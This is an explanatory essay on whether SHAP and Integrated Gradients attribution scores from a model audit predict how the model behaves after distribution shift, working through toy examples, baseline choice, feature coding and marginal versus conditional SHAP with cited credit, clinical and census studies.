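# Do Feature Attributions from an Audit Predict How a Model Behaves After Distribution Shift?

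## What an attribution audit measures and what it is asked to predict

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine learning model by giving each input feature a number for how much it contributed. Features can be columns in a table, words in a document or pixels in an image. Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's chance of repaying a loan at 70%, against 60% for the average applicant. The attribution might be +15 points for income and −5 points for existing debts. These numbers describe how the model reached its output, and they don't show whether a higher income makes people more likely to repay.

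Organisations often compute such scores as part of an audit, before or during a model's use. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of those already using AI had some method for explaining their models, and 64% used SHAP, the best-known family of attribution methods.

In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict from clinical notes whether a spine surgery patient would go home the next day. Their data covered 1,956 hospital stays at one medical center, 438 of which ended in a next-day discharge. Attribution scores showed that the model relied on words such as "discharge" and "dc", which can reflect a decision that staff have already made. The team masked such words in the training notes and retrained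 the model. The new model's probabilities matched observed frequencies better, but it was not consistently better at telling the two groups of patients apart, and it identified fewer of the actual next-day discharges.

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) compared three small open language models with LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees, using SHAP as the audit baseline. They saw "a caution for deployment" when a language model's stated reasons disagreed with its SHAP scores, or when the pattern of those scores differed from LightGBM's.

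One team's data came from a single hospital, and the other's was a single set of loans from 2007 to 2016. Both tested their models on cases from the same pool as the rest of their data, so neither study can show whether the scores predict anything about another hospital or a later year. It is uncertain whether scores on the audit data predict behaviour on the deployment data.

### Shapley values and SHAP

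Most attribution audits rest on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Imagine the members joining one at a time. Each newcomer changes the earnings by some amount, which usually depends on who is already there. A member's Shapley value is the average of those amounts over every possible order of joining. To explain a model, as Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, put it, one treats the features as the players and the model's output as what they earn. With $n$ features in all, feature $i$ gets

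$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $S$ is a set of features already revealed. The term in square brackets is what feature $i$ adds when it is revealed after $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

The remaining symbol, $v$, is the value function, which defines the model's output when only some features are known. Game theory does not specify this function. A credit model cannot run on half an application, so someone has to decide how to fill in the rest.

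Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to model outputs. They defined $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known features. Since that is hard to compute, they approximated it by treating the features as independent of one another. The definition and the approximation have since become two rival methods, which Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, set side by side. Marginal SHAP holds the known features at their actual values and draws the rest from the data without regard to them:

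$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_S$ the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the random fill-ins. Conditional SHAP uses only fill-ins that fit the known values. Marginal SHAP is the more common in practice because it is far easier to sample. The data that supply the fill-ins are the baseline, and a different baseline can give different scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls Shapley values the "de facto" standard for feature attribution, and in the same breath describes a framework that has broken up over what it means for a feature to be absent.

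Part of SHAP's appeal is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee considered explanations that give each feature a score and add the scores up, and they required three properties. The scores plus a fixed starting value must equal the output being explained. A missing feature must get a score of zero. If a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, its score must not fall. Once the value function is fixed, only Shapley values satisfy all three properties, none of which concerns data that arrive later.

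A toy case is small enough to work by hand. There are two features, each either +1 or −1, and in the audit data they always agree: half the cases are (+1, +1) and half are (−1, −1). The model simply outputs feature 1. An auditor wants marginal SHAP scores for the case (+1, +1), with the audit data as baseline, and needs four values of $v$:

- With nothing known, $v$ is the average output over the audit data, which is 0.
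- With feature 1 known to be +1, the computation runs the model on (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) equally often. The output is +1 both times, so $v=1$.
- With feature 2 known to be +1, the computation runs the model on (+1, +1) and (−1, +1). The outputs +1 and −1 average to 0.
- With both known, $v$ is the actual output, 1.

There are only two orders in which to reveal two features.

| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
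|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, then feature 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Feature 2, then feature 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0 |

So feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through the same case with 0 and 1 in place of −1 and +1, and also gets zero for the second feature. The scores add up to the output (1) minus the average output on the baseline (0), a property called completeness. Two of the inputs in the calculation, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), never occur in the audit data. Running the model on such a combination is called an off-manifold query, and marginal SHAP makes many of them.

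Auditors usually want to judge a feature across many inputs, so they compute its aggregate SHAP value, which is the average absolute score over those inputs. At (−1, −1) the scores in the toy example are −1 and 0, so the aggregate values are 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. Without the absolute value, feature 1's scores would cancel and it would look irrelevant. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, practitioners typically focus on features with large aggregate values and discard those with small ones.

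The exact calculation becomes too large for real models, since $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets. The loan data used by AlMarri and colleagues had 21 features, so each applicant had about two million subsets. They instead sampled four random feature orders and used five representative loans as a baseline, which took about 440 model runs for each of 250 loans. Published SHAP values for sizeable models are often estimates of this kind.

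### Integrated Gradients

The main alternative for neural networks comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as an all-black image, and follows a straight line to the actual input $x$. Along the way it adds up the gradient, meaning how steeply the output responds to a small change in each feature:

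$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores are also complete, meaning they sum to $f(x)-f(x')$. With several baseline inputs, one averages the scores across them. In the toy case, the baseline (−1, −1) gives scores of 2 and 0, (+1, +1) gives 0 and 0, and the average is again 1 and 0. The method also takes little compute, 20 to 300 gradient computations per input by its inventors' count.

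Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues take a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and actual input (1, 3). Feature 1 is the smaller all along the straight line from baseline to input, so Integrated Gradients credits it with the entire output of 1. Shapley values are computed by switching the features on one at a time and averaging over both orders. The output stays at 0 until both features are on, so whichever comes second gets the credit, and each ends up with ½. Both answers are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, call a preference for either somewhat subjective.

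Completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It doesn't guarantee that changing a feature with a large score will change the output, let alone that the model will perform well next year.

### What can change after release

A distribution shift is a difference between the audit data and the deployment data, either in the inputs or in how inputs relate to correct answers. Here $P(x)$ is how often each input $x$ occurs, and $P(y\mid x)$ is how likely each answer $y$ is to be correct for that input. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines two standard types of shift: covariate shift, in which only $P(x)$ changes, and concept shift, in which only $P(y\mid x)$ changes.

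Suppose that in the toy audit data the correct answer is always the value that the two features share, so the model is always right. Now suppose a covariate shift raises (+1, +1) from 50% to 90% of cases. The model's average output rises from 0 to 0.8, but its output for each case is unchanged and still correct.

Suppose a concept shift flips the sign of the correct answer but leaves the inputs unchanged. Accuracy drops from 100% to zero, but the SHAP scores stay the same because the model and inputs have not changed and the formula does not include the correct answer $y$. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models used in education, describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest kind to adapt to, because the link between inputs and answers is what these models try to learn.

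When a correlation breaks, the inputs change, but it can be unclear whether the correct answer has changed too. Suppose two features that always agreed in the audit data now sometimes differ, so that all four combinations of +1 and −1 are equally common. The audit data contain no case of (+1, −1), so there is no old answer to compare with the new one. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that existing definitions of concept shift fail for this reason. It instead matches new inputs to old ones using the pairing with the smallest total distance, then compares the answers within each pair. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) takes the same approach. This fixes the definition but would not help the toy auditor much, because (+1, −1) is equally far from (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), so distance does not indicate which feature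 the correct answer will follow.

### What auditors conclude from the scores

An auditor who sees a score of 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2 may conclude that the model uses feature 1, that it does not use feature 2, and that it will behave in a certain way on new data.

The claims about use and non-use describe the current model. Anyone who can run the model can check them by changing one feature, holding the other fixed, and looking at the output. Both claims are true in the toy case, though whether SHAP scores support such claims for complicated models is disputed. Only the claim about new data is a forecast. It combines a prediction of what the model will output with a prediction of whether that output will be right, and the two are better kept separate.

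A model that isn't retrained responds to a given input after release exactly as it did before. The auditor can therefore run the toy model at (+1, −1) before release and see that it outputs +1, without using any attributions. She doesn't know which inputs will turn up, and that is harder to find out. With thousands of features she can't try every combination, so a summary that helped her choose which inputs to test would be useful.

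Accuracy after the shift also depends on which feature the correct answer follows. Suppose the correlation breaks as before, with all four combinations equally common. If the correct answer follows feature 1, the model is always right, but if it follows feature 2, the model is wrong whenever the features differ, which is half the time. The attribution scores on the audit data are 1 and 0 in both cases, and more computation on the same data would not distinguish them. *Explanation Shift* (2023), a paper on monitoring models in use, cites theorems on the impossibility of predicting a model's degradation, and the toy case gives some intuition for why.

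The scores can still help with forecasting. An auditor who knows from elsewhere that feature 1 is fragile can combine that knowledge with its score of 1 and expect problems after a shift. The hospital audit worked this way. Cho and colleagues masked a word only if it ranked high on SHAP and also matched a list of discharge-related terms that they had fixed in advance. They used the list to decide which words were suspect and the scores to find which of those words the model relied on. They concede that some of the masked language may have been legitimate clinical planning.

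Financial regulators give explanation tools different roles. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to check that a model's design is sound, generally before first use. It treats comparing outputs with real outcomes and monitoring after release as separate work. The guidance is not binding and excludes generative and agentic AI. The insurance supervisors' international association has gone a little further, suggesting that insurers might deploy complex AI systems only together with tools such as Shapley values, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper. The paper also lists weaknesses of such tools, including that an explanation may not hold for a broader population.

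### When a warning is useful

Sensitivity and specificity measure how reliably attributions warn of failure. Sensitivity is the share of failing models that an auditor flagged, and specificity is the share of sound models that she left unflagged. Suppose an auditor examines 100 models and flags those with worrying attribution scores. After release, 20 of the 100 fail by a standard set in advance, such as a five-point drop in accuracy. If she flagged 18 of the 20 failures and 40 of the 80 sound models, her sensitivity is 90% and her specificity is 50%.

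Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone, since flagging every model gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. An auditor who ignores the scores and flags each model with a probability of 90% can expect to catch 90% of the failures and clear 10% of the sound models. Random flagging always gives two figures that add up to 100% on average, which makes 100% the baseline for judging an audit. The auditor with 90% sensitivity and 50% specificity is well above it, at 140%. She still raises 40 false alarms for 18 hits, because sound models outnumber failing ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a failure would be compared with holding back a sound model.

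In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) apply these two measures to attribution scores, with random guessing as the comparison. They judge an auditor's rule by its performance on the least favourable model in a class. Under fairly mild assumptions, they prove that no rule based only on a feature's SHAP or Integrated Gradients score can be guaranteed to beat guessing at inferring how a model responds to changes in that feature. Such a rule could still do reasonably well on the models people actually train, so its performance on those models has to be checked as well.

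## Choosing the baseline

An attribution audit starts with a choice of baseline. Marginal SHAP uses the baseline to fill in values for omitted features, and Integrated Gradients uses it as the starting point of its path. Because both methods satisfy completeness, the baseline also determines what the scores must add up to.

A climate example illustrates the size of the effect. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a small neural network on simulated maps of one year's surface temperatures to estimate the global average temperature that outside forces such as sunlight and greenhouse gases would produce. The network's output for one 2022 map was 15.4°C, which they explained against four baselines.

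| Baseline map | Output on the baseline | Scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | +15.4°C |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C |

The baseline also changed which regions scored as important. The Himalayas scored high against an 1850–1880 baseline but not against zeros, while many parts of the deep tropics scored high only against zeros. Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP for neural networks gave almost identical maps with the same baseline, so in this case the choice of baseline affected the maps far more than the choice of method.

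Auditors usually pick one of five kinds of baseline:

- Zeros are simple, and many gradient tools use them. They suit some data badly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call a zero baseline almost always wrong for images, and *OperatorSHAP* (2026) advises against it for physical quantities such as density, where zero may be impossible.
- With the mean, the scores describe what is unusual about a case. The mean may not resemble any real case, though: an average applicant might own 0.4 of a home.
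- A single reference case is cheap, because each subset of features needs only one model run. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* cautions that tabular data rarely contain a neutral one.
- A sample of training data makes the scores depend less on any one case. *FRInGe* (2026) notes that this makes Integrated Gradients more stable in practice, and *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) calls SHAP scores based on such a sample more accurate than those based on one fixed case.
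- A chosen subgroup can fit the decision at hand. Pliatsika, in *We need to explain our explanations*, gives the example of a 75-year-old man's risk of dying within 15 years, which doctors would rather compare with that of other men his age than with the general population's. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tries something similar with weather-like systems, drawing the baseline from real states close to the one it explains.

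### The linear case

A linear model shows exactly how the baseline enters the scores. Let the model be $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$, and let $\mu_j$ be the mean of feature $j$ in the baseline. For marginal SHAP, when the features in $S$ are known,

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\mu_j$$

Revealing feature $i$ replaces $w_i\mu_i$ with $w_ix_i$ and leaves every other term alone. It therefore adds the same amount in every order, and that amount is its Shapley value:

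$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

The score is the coefficient $w_i$ times the feature's distance from its baseline mean. Integrated Gradients, averaged over the same baseline, gives the same score because the gradient is $w_i$ along the whole path. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits Integrated Gradients into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. The baseline affects only the distance in a linear model, but in a nonlinear model it also changes which gradients are accumulated along the path.

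Suppose a lender's model adds 0.02 to an applicant's credit score for every thousand of income, and an applicant earns 60 thousand. If the mean income in the baseline is 50 thousand, the attribution for her income is 0.02 × (60 − 50) = +0.2. If the mean is 70 thousand, the attribution is −0.2. One report would list income as a point in her favour and the other as a point against her, even though the model is the same and income contributes 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 to her credit score in both cases.

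Suppose half the audited applicants earned 40 and half earned 60, and a year later half the applicants earn 60 and half earn 80. If an auditor recomputes the scores with the new applicants as the baseline, the score for an income of 60 changes from +0.2 to −0.2. The auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model now treats an applicant with that income differently.

The aggregate SHAP value can err the other way. With the new baseline it is still 0.2, because everyone is still 10 away from the mean. But the average credit score has risen by 0.4, which could push many more people over a fixed approval threshold. If the auditor had kept the old baseline, the aggregate value would have doubled to 0.4. The same choice comes up again in monitoring.

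*RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data hardly matters unless the reference distribution has shifted away from the training data. That is reasonable for explaining how a model behaves today, but it is of little help in predicting how the model will behave after a shift.

### Baselines in tests of attribution methods

Two of the most popular tests of whether attribution scores match what an image model responds to need a baseline themselves, so an auditor can't use them to choose a baseline without first choosing one for the test. A deletion test replaces pixels with baseline values, starting with the highest-scoring pixels. If the attribution method is good, the output for the predicted class should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of baseline values and restores the highest-scoring pixels first.

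In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with 11 baselines, including zeros, averages and random noise. On the deletion test, the best-scoring attribution method changed with the baseline.

Which attribution method does better can depend on the baseline. Suppose a linear model gives two pixels weights of 3 and 1, and their values are 1 and 5. Setting them to zero lowers the output by 3 and 5, so a method that ranks the second pixel first does better. Lowering each pixel by the same small amount has three times the effect on the first pixel, so a method that ranks by weight alone does better. Picard and colleagues state general versions of both results, with random noise in the second. They specify noise between 0 and 1, which would raise the output wherever a weight is positive. The second result needs noise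 that is negative on average, but with that correction the better method still depends on the baseline.

Insertion rankings looked steadier, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the model's training data, so the test mostly measured how the model responds to unfamiliar images. Existing baselines that removed more information from an image also pushed it further from the training data. The team's new baseline, an image optimised so that the classifier's last layer receives only zeros, handled this trade-off better, but an auditor would need a different one for each model.

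Realistic replacements are also flawed, because they can put back the feature the test is meant to remove. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator that repaints the background will paint more snow, and the test will not detect that the classifier relies on snow.

For classifiers, Mamalakis and colleagues recommend a single baseline that carries no information about any class. Such an image is hard to find, since Picard and colleagues' classifier confidently predicted a class for most of the pure baseline images. Tests also don't always distinguish between baselines. *OperatorSHAP*, which explains models of physical systems, reports about the same measured faithfulness with a zero baseline as with a mean baseline, and warns that the two sets of scores need not be correlated. Passing a deletion test with one baseline is therefore weak evidence that an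 attribution method would pass with another.

### Running the same audit twice

When an auditor chooses the training data as the baseline, it is seldom practical to use all of it, so she draws a random sample, often of about 100 rows. Suppose incomes in the example have a standard deviation of 30 thousand. The mean of 100 random incomes will typically differ from the true mean by about 3 thousand, which moves every income score by 0.06. That is enough to reverse the order of two features with similar scores. With 1,600 rows, the typical error falls to 0.015.

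In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They kept the trained model and the cases fixed, ran SHAP five times with different samples of 100 rows, and compared every pair of runs. One model was a neural network that predicts serious payment trouble from ten features, using data on 45,000 borrowers. The set of top three features differed in 49% of the comparisons, and the top feature in 43%. With samples of 1,600 rows, the set of top three still differed in 19%. On two smaller datasets, with 988 and 392 people, the top feature differed in only 4% to 6% of comparisons.

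The scores themselves moved little. Many were close together, so small movements reordered them, and an auditor can trust the rough size of a score more than its rank. A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. The model gave one German loan applicant a 94% chance of being a bad credit risk, and across five runs the applicant's number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. No feature made the top three more than three times. (With 16 features in that dataset, the software also sampled which subsets to try, so the baseline rows may not account for all of this.)

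Cluster centres, which summarise the training data in a few representative points, make the runs agree much more closely, but they also change the baseline. For a decision tree on the borrower data, 89% of the explanations based on cluster centres had different top three features from the explanation based on the full training data, compared with 6% of those based on random samples. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that the scores measure what was intended.

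### How features are coded

The value of $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ also depends on how $x_i$ is coded. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied ordinary choices such as grouping ages into ranges. For one person in US census data, age was the top feature, with a score of 0.99. They then grouped ages into 12 equal-width ranges and represented each range by its median age. With the same model, the score fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place.

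They also retrained the model on grouped ages, and for some people the rank of age moved by up to 20 places. Those results are harder to interpret because a model that receives only broad age ranges may actually use age less, in which case the scores should change.

In the income example, suppose the explanation step codes every income from 40 to 60 as 50, and the baseline mean stays at 50. The applicant's attribution for income drops from +0.2 to zero, although the coefficient is still 0.02. An auditor who took the zero to mean that income is irrelevant would wrongly expect rising incomes to have no effect.

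Splitting a feature can also give several columns credit for the same fact. For example, a yes-or-no question about smoking can become two columns, "smoker" and "non-smoker". Hwang, Bell and colleagues add the scores of such columns together, and Pliatsika suggests treating the columns as one feature from the start.

### The baseline as a question

A good reply to part of this objection is that each baseline poses a different question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites social science research which found that people explain events by contrast, asking "Why P rather than Q?" *The Explanation Game* (2019) holds that whoever wants the explanation should deliberately choose a baseline that poses one such question. On this view the two income scores do not conflict, because income puts the applicant above a group that averages 50 and below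 a group that averages 70. Sarpong and Commey conclude that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only correct one.

Pliatsika illustrates the point with invented data about auditions for a survival show, where the rules for "yes", "maybe" and "no" are known. One woman got a "no". With all contestants as the baseline, her muscle mass mattered most. Pliatsika then explained the "maybe" outcome, using only people who got a "maybe" as the baseline. Muscle mass now contributed nothing, and gender was the main reason. The second explanation fits the question of why she didn't get a "maybe", because under the rules a man with her muscle mass would have got one.

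The reply accounts for disagreements between baselines, but not between repeated runs, where the answer changes even though the question stays the same. It also doesn't help the auditor forecast the model's behavior, because why a model scored someone above last year's average applicant is a different question from how it will score next year's applicants.

### Does disclosure help a forecast?

Pliatsika proposes that a "Shapley Card" accompany the scores. The card would list the purpose of the explanation, the case, the model, the exact output explained, the baseline data, any grouping of features, the method for filling in missing values, and the approximation error. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist that includes much of the same information, plus random seeds. Hwang, Lee and colleagues would add the range of each score and rank over several runs.

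In the income example, an overseer reads that income has an attribution of +0.2 for an applicant who earns 60. From this alone she can't tell whether higher incomes raise or lower the output, because a coefficient of 0.02 with a baseline mean of 50 gives +0.2, and so does a coefficient of −0.02 with a mean of 70. If she then learns from a card that the model is linear and the mean is 50, she can divide 0.2 by 10, the difference between the applicant's income and the mean, to get the coefficient of 0.02. With that she can predict the income term for any future applicant. She can also predict that a rise in mean income to 70 will raise the average credit score by 0.4, if nothing else changes.

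Stating the baseline on the card helps less when the model is nonlinear. Suppose a second model treats income the same way up to 60, but income above 60 adds nothing to its output. If nobody in the baseline earns more than 60, this model also gives the applicant's income an attribution of +0.2, with the same baseline on its card. For someone who earns 80, though, the income term is 1.6 in the first model and 1.2 in the second. The overseer could find this difference by running both models at an income of 80, but not from the attribution scores.

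Pliatsika shows that, for any model, changing the baseline changes the sum of a case's scores by exactly the difference between the average outputs on the two baselines. This follows from completeness. An overseer could use it to predict the new sum after a population shift, though not how that sum will be divided among the features. However, she would first need the average output on the new population, and to get it she would have to observe much of the behaviour she wanted to forecast.

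The card also has no entry for how income will relate to repayment next year, so she can't use it to judge whether the outputs will be right. Pliatsika's case studies compare explanations under different settings and do not measure whether readers with a card forecast better than readers without one. They come closest to a successful prediction with some contestants whom the audition model had wrongly given a "no". Those contestants' scores suggested that the model undervalued height. Running the model with only height changed confirmed this, as the model switched to "maybe" at about 50.3 when the true threshold was 50.

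Cards could prompt more checks like this if they gave each feature's range in the baseline as well as its mean. If an overseer expects applicants earning 80 and reads that no income in the audit exceeded 60, they know that the auditor never ran the model on incomes that high.

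## Filling in missing features with realistic or unrealistic values

Marginal SHAP tests the model on combinations of values that no applicant in the audit has, although it never uses an income outside the range found in the audit. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from US census data, where a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Suppose a man has never married, and the calculation keeps his marital status but treats his "relationship" value, which records his role in the household, as missing. Marginal SHAP fills in that value from other people's rows, some of which belong to husbands, so the model sometimes has to score a husband who has never married.

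Off-manifold queries like this arise because the marginal value function, $v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$, ignores the known values $x_S$ when it draws the fill-ins $X_{\bar S}$. Conditional SHAP uses

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

which averages only over people who share the known values. No husband in the data has never married, so the combination doesn't come up. The two formulas agree when the features are independent of one another, which is rare in real data.

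Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version of SHAP for decision trees, default to marginal SHAP, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). However, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional formula the standard one. An auditor who reads about the conditional formula and then runs TreeSHAP with its default settings may therefore report a different quantity.

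### Credit for a feature the model never uses

In the toy data the two features always agree, and the model outputs feature 1. Switching from marginal to conditional SHAP at (+1, +1) changes only one of the four values of $v$, the one where only feature 2 is known. Every case in the audit data with feature 2 at +1 also has feature 1 at +1, so the expected output becomes 1.

| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
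|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Whichever feature comes first now adds 1, and the other adds 0. Each feature therefore scores ½ when averaged over the two orders, whereas marginal SHAP gave 1 and 0. Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to a feature the model does not use, which Janzing and colleagues regard as a decisive objection to it.

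Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out how large this credit is for a linear model $f=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$. If both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$, the conditional score of feature 2 is

$$\phi_2=\beta_2x_2+\frac{\rho}{2}\bigl(\beta_1x_2-\beta_2x_1\bigr)$$

For a model that ignores feature 2, $\beta_2$ is zero and the score is $\rho\beta_1x_2/2$, so its size depends on how closely feature 2 tracks feature 1 in the audit data. In the toy case, $\rho$ and $\beta_1$ are both 1, which gives ½ again. With a correlation of 0.5 the score would be ¼, and with no correlation it would be zero.

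Similarly, for the census model, marginal SHAP gave marital status more credit than relationship, a sign that the model relies more directly on marital status. Conditional SHAP gave them equal credit because the two columns are highly correlated.

Now suppose the correlation in the toy example breaks after release and all four combinations become equally common. At (+1, −1) the model outputs +1. An auditor who used the marginal scores to predict the model's response would correctly expect feature 1 to decide the output. If she used the conditional scores instead, she would expect the two features' equal and opposite contributions to cancel, giving an output near 0.

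The difference also affects whether an auditor can warn of failures. Suppose she reviews 100 models, of which 50 output feature 1 and 50 output feature 2, and she knows from another source that the correct answer will follow feature 1 after the shift. If she flags every model with a nonzero marginal score for feature 2, she catches all 50 failures and raises no false alarms. The conditional scores are ½ and ½ for all 100 models, so she can't use them to tell which models will fail.

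Conditional scores can change when the model does not, as marginal scores can when computed against a new baseline. If the auditor recomputes the conditional scores after the correlation breaks, the score of feature 2 drops from ½ to zero.

### The case for realistic inputs

The toy model behaves as simply at (+1, −1) as it does on the audit data, but real models may not. Training pushes a model towards sensible outputs where there are data, and its outputs elsewhere can be nearly arbitrary. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye and colleagues argue that explanations should not depend on such outputs, and they support this with several experiments.

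One experiment used an outlier detector. Each synthetic data point had 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden value, except that in 1% of points the first five features were readings of the opposite value. The detector identified these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should score those five features highest. Marginal SHAP got this wrong in a quarter of cases when there was very little noise and in two-thirds when there was the most. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Marginal SHAP fills in missing features by splicing ordinary points together, which often produces inputs that the detector flags as outliers.

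In another experiment, the team hid a model's use of a feature. They trained a neural network on the census data, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when only a person's sex changed. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. Its marginal score for sex was zero, but conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks. Since other columns largely reveal a person's sex, a model can treat men and women differently without using the sex column.

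That zero would mislead an auditor who wants to know how the new network treats the people in the data, because it treats them almost exactly as the old one did. But the zero is accurate about what happens when sex alone changes, which could matter after a shift. If sex and household role were related differently in a new population, the two networks could start to disagree, and an auditor couldn't foresee this from their similar conditional scores.

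Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a general version of this. Conditional SHAP must give two models equal scores if they agree on every realistic input, but marginal SHAP is guaranteed to do so only if they agree on every possible input. If two models agree on a region that contains a share $Q$ of the filled-in inputs, and no output is larger than $B$ in absolute value, their values of $v$ can differ by at most $2B(1-Q)$.

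The toy data reach this limit. One model outputs feature 1, the other outputs feature 2, and they agree on all the audit data. When only feature 1 is known, half of the marginal queries are off-manifold, so the limit is 2 × 1 × ½ = 1. The value of $v$ is 1 for one model and 0 for the other, a difference of 1.

Such differences can arise even when no one is trying to hide anything. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) describes how many models can fit the data well while using two nearly interchangeable features differently, which makes marginal scores unstable from one model to the next.

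Lin and colleagues find it "perhaps reasonable" that models with equal predictions on all realistic inputs should get equal scores. That is fair as long as the realistic inputs stay the same, but it seriously limits forecasting, because a conditional score contains no information about how a model behaves on inputs missing from the audit data.

Conditional SHAP is also hard to compute, because nobody knows the true distribution of the missing features given the known ones. Frye and colleagues tried two ways of estimating conditional SHAP. One trains a generator to fill in realistic values, and the other trains a second network to predict the model's output directly from incomplete inputs. They tested both on survey data about drug use, with ten yes-or-no features, where they could compute the best possible result. The second network had an error of 0.0441, against 0.0436 for the best possible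 result and 0.0536 for the generator. It also needed about a tenth as many model runs as the generator, though an auditor has to train a new network for every model.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, point out that with this approach, a flexible enough network memorises the audit data. If an applicant's income is unique, the only row that matches it is her own, so her income alone appears to determine the model's output. The same is true of any other feature with a unique value, so if all her values are unique, every feature gets the same score, whatever the model does.

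### The case for changing one input at a time

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's actual attributes from the numbers that go into the model. If someone types a different income into a credit model, the applicant's age stays the same, however strongly age and income correlate in the population. They argue that to find out what an input does, one should set it and let the other inputs vary as they usually do. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as $do(X_S=x_S)$, and it leads to the marginal formula. The conditional formula gives the output one would expect after learning that a person has the values $x_S$, which are also evidence about the person's other features.

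Rozenfeld calls conditional SHAP fundamentally flawed. He argues that it treats every correlation between two features as if each caused the other, then averages over both directions. The resulting score mixes how the model uses a feature with how that feature relates to others. When a correlation breaks, only the relation between features changes, so an auditor preparing for such a break needs to separate it from the model's use of each feature.

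His objection is weaker when features influence each other. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) computes scores that account for how features affect one another in the world. For a linear model with two features, these scores equal the marginal ones if the features share a hidden cause, and the conditional ones if the features influence each other in a cycle.

Janzing and colleagues compared the methods on linear models, for which they could write down the right answer. They ran 1,000 trials on simulated data with three features, a similar test with ten, and another 1,000 trials on smartphone motion data. Marginal SHAP came closer to the right answer, but they had defined that answer as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly what marginal SHAP computes for a linear model. Linear models also behave predictably far from the data, so off-manifold queries do little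 harm.

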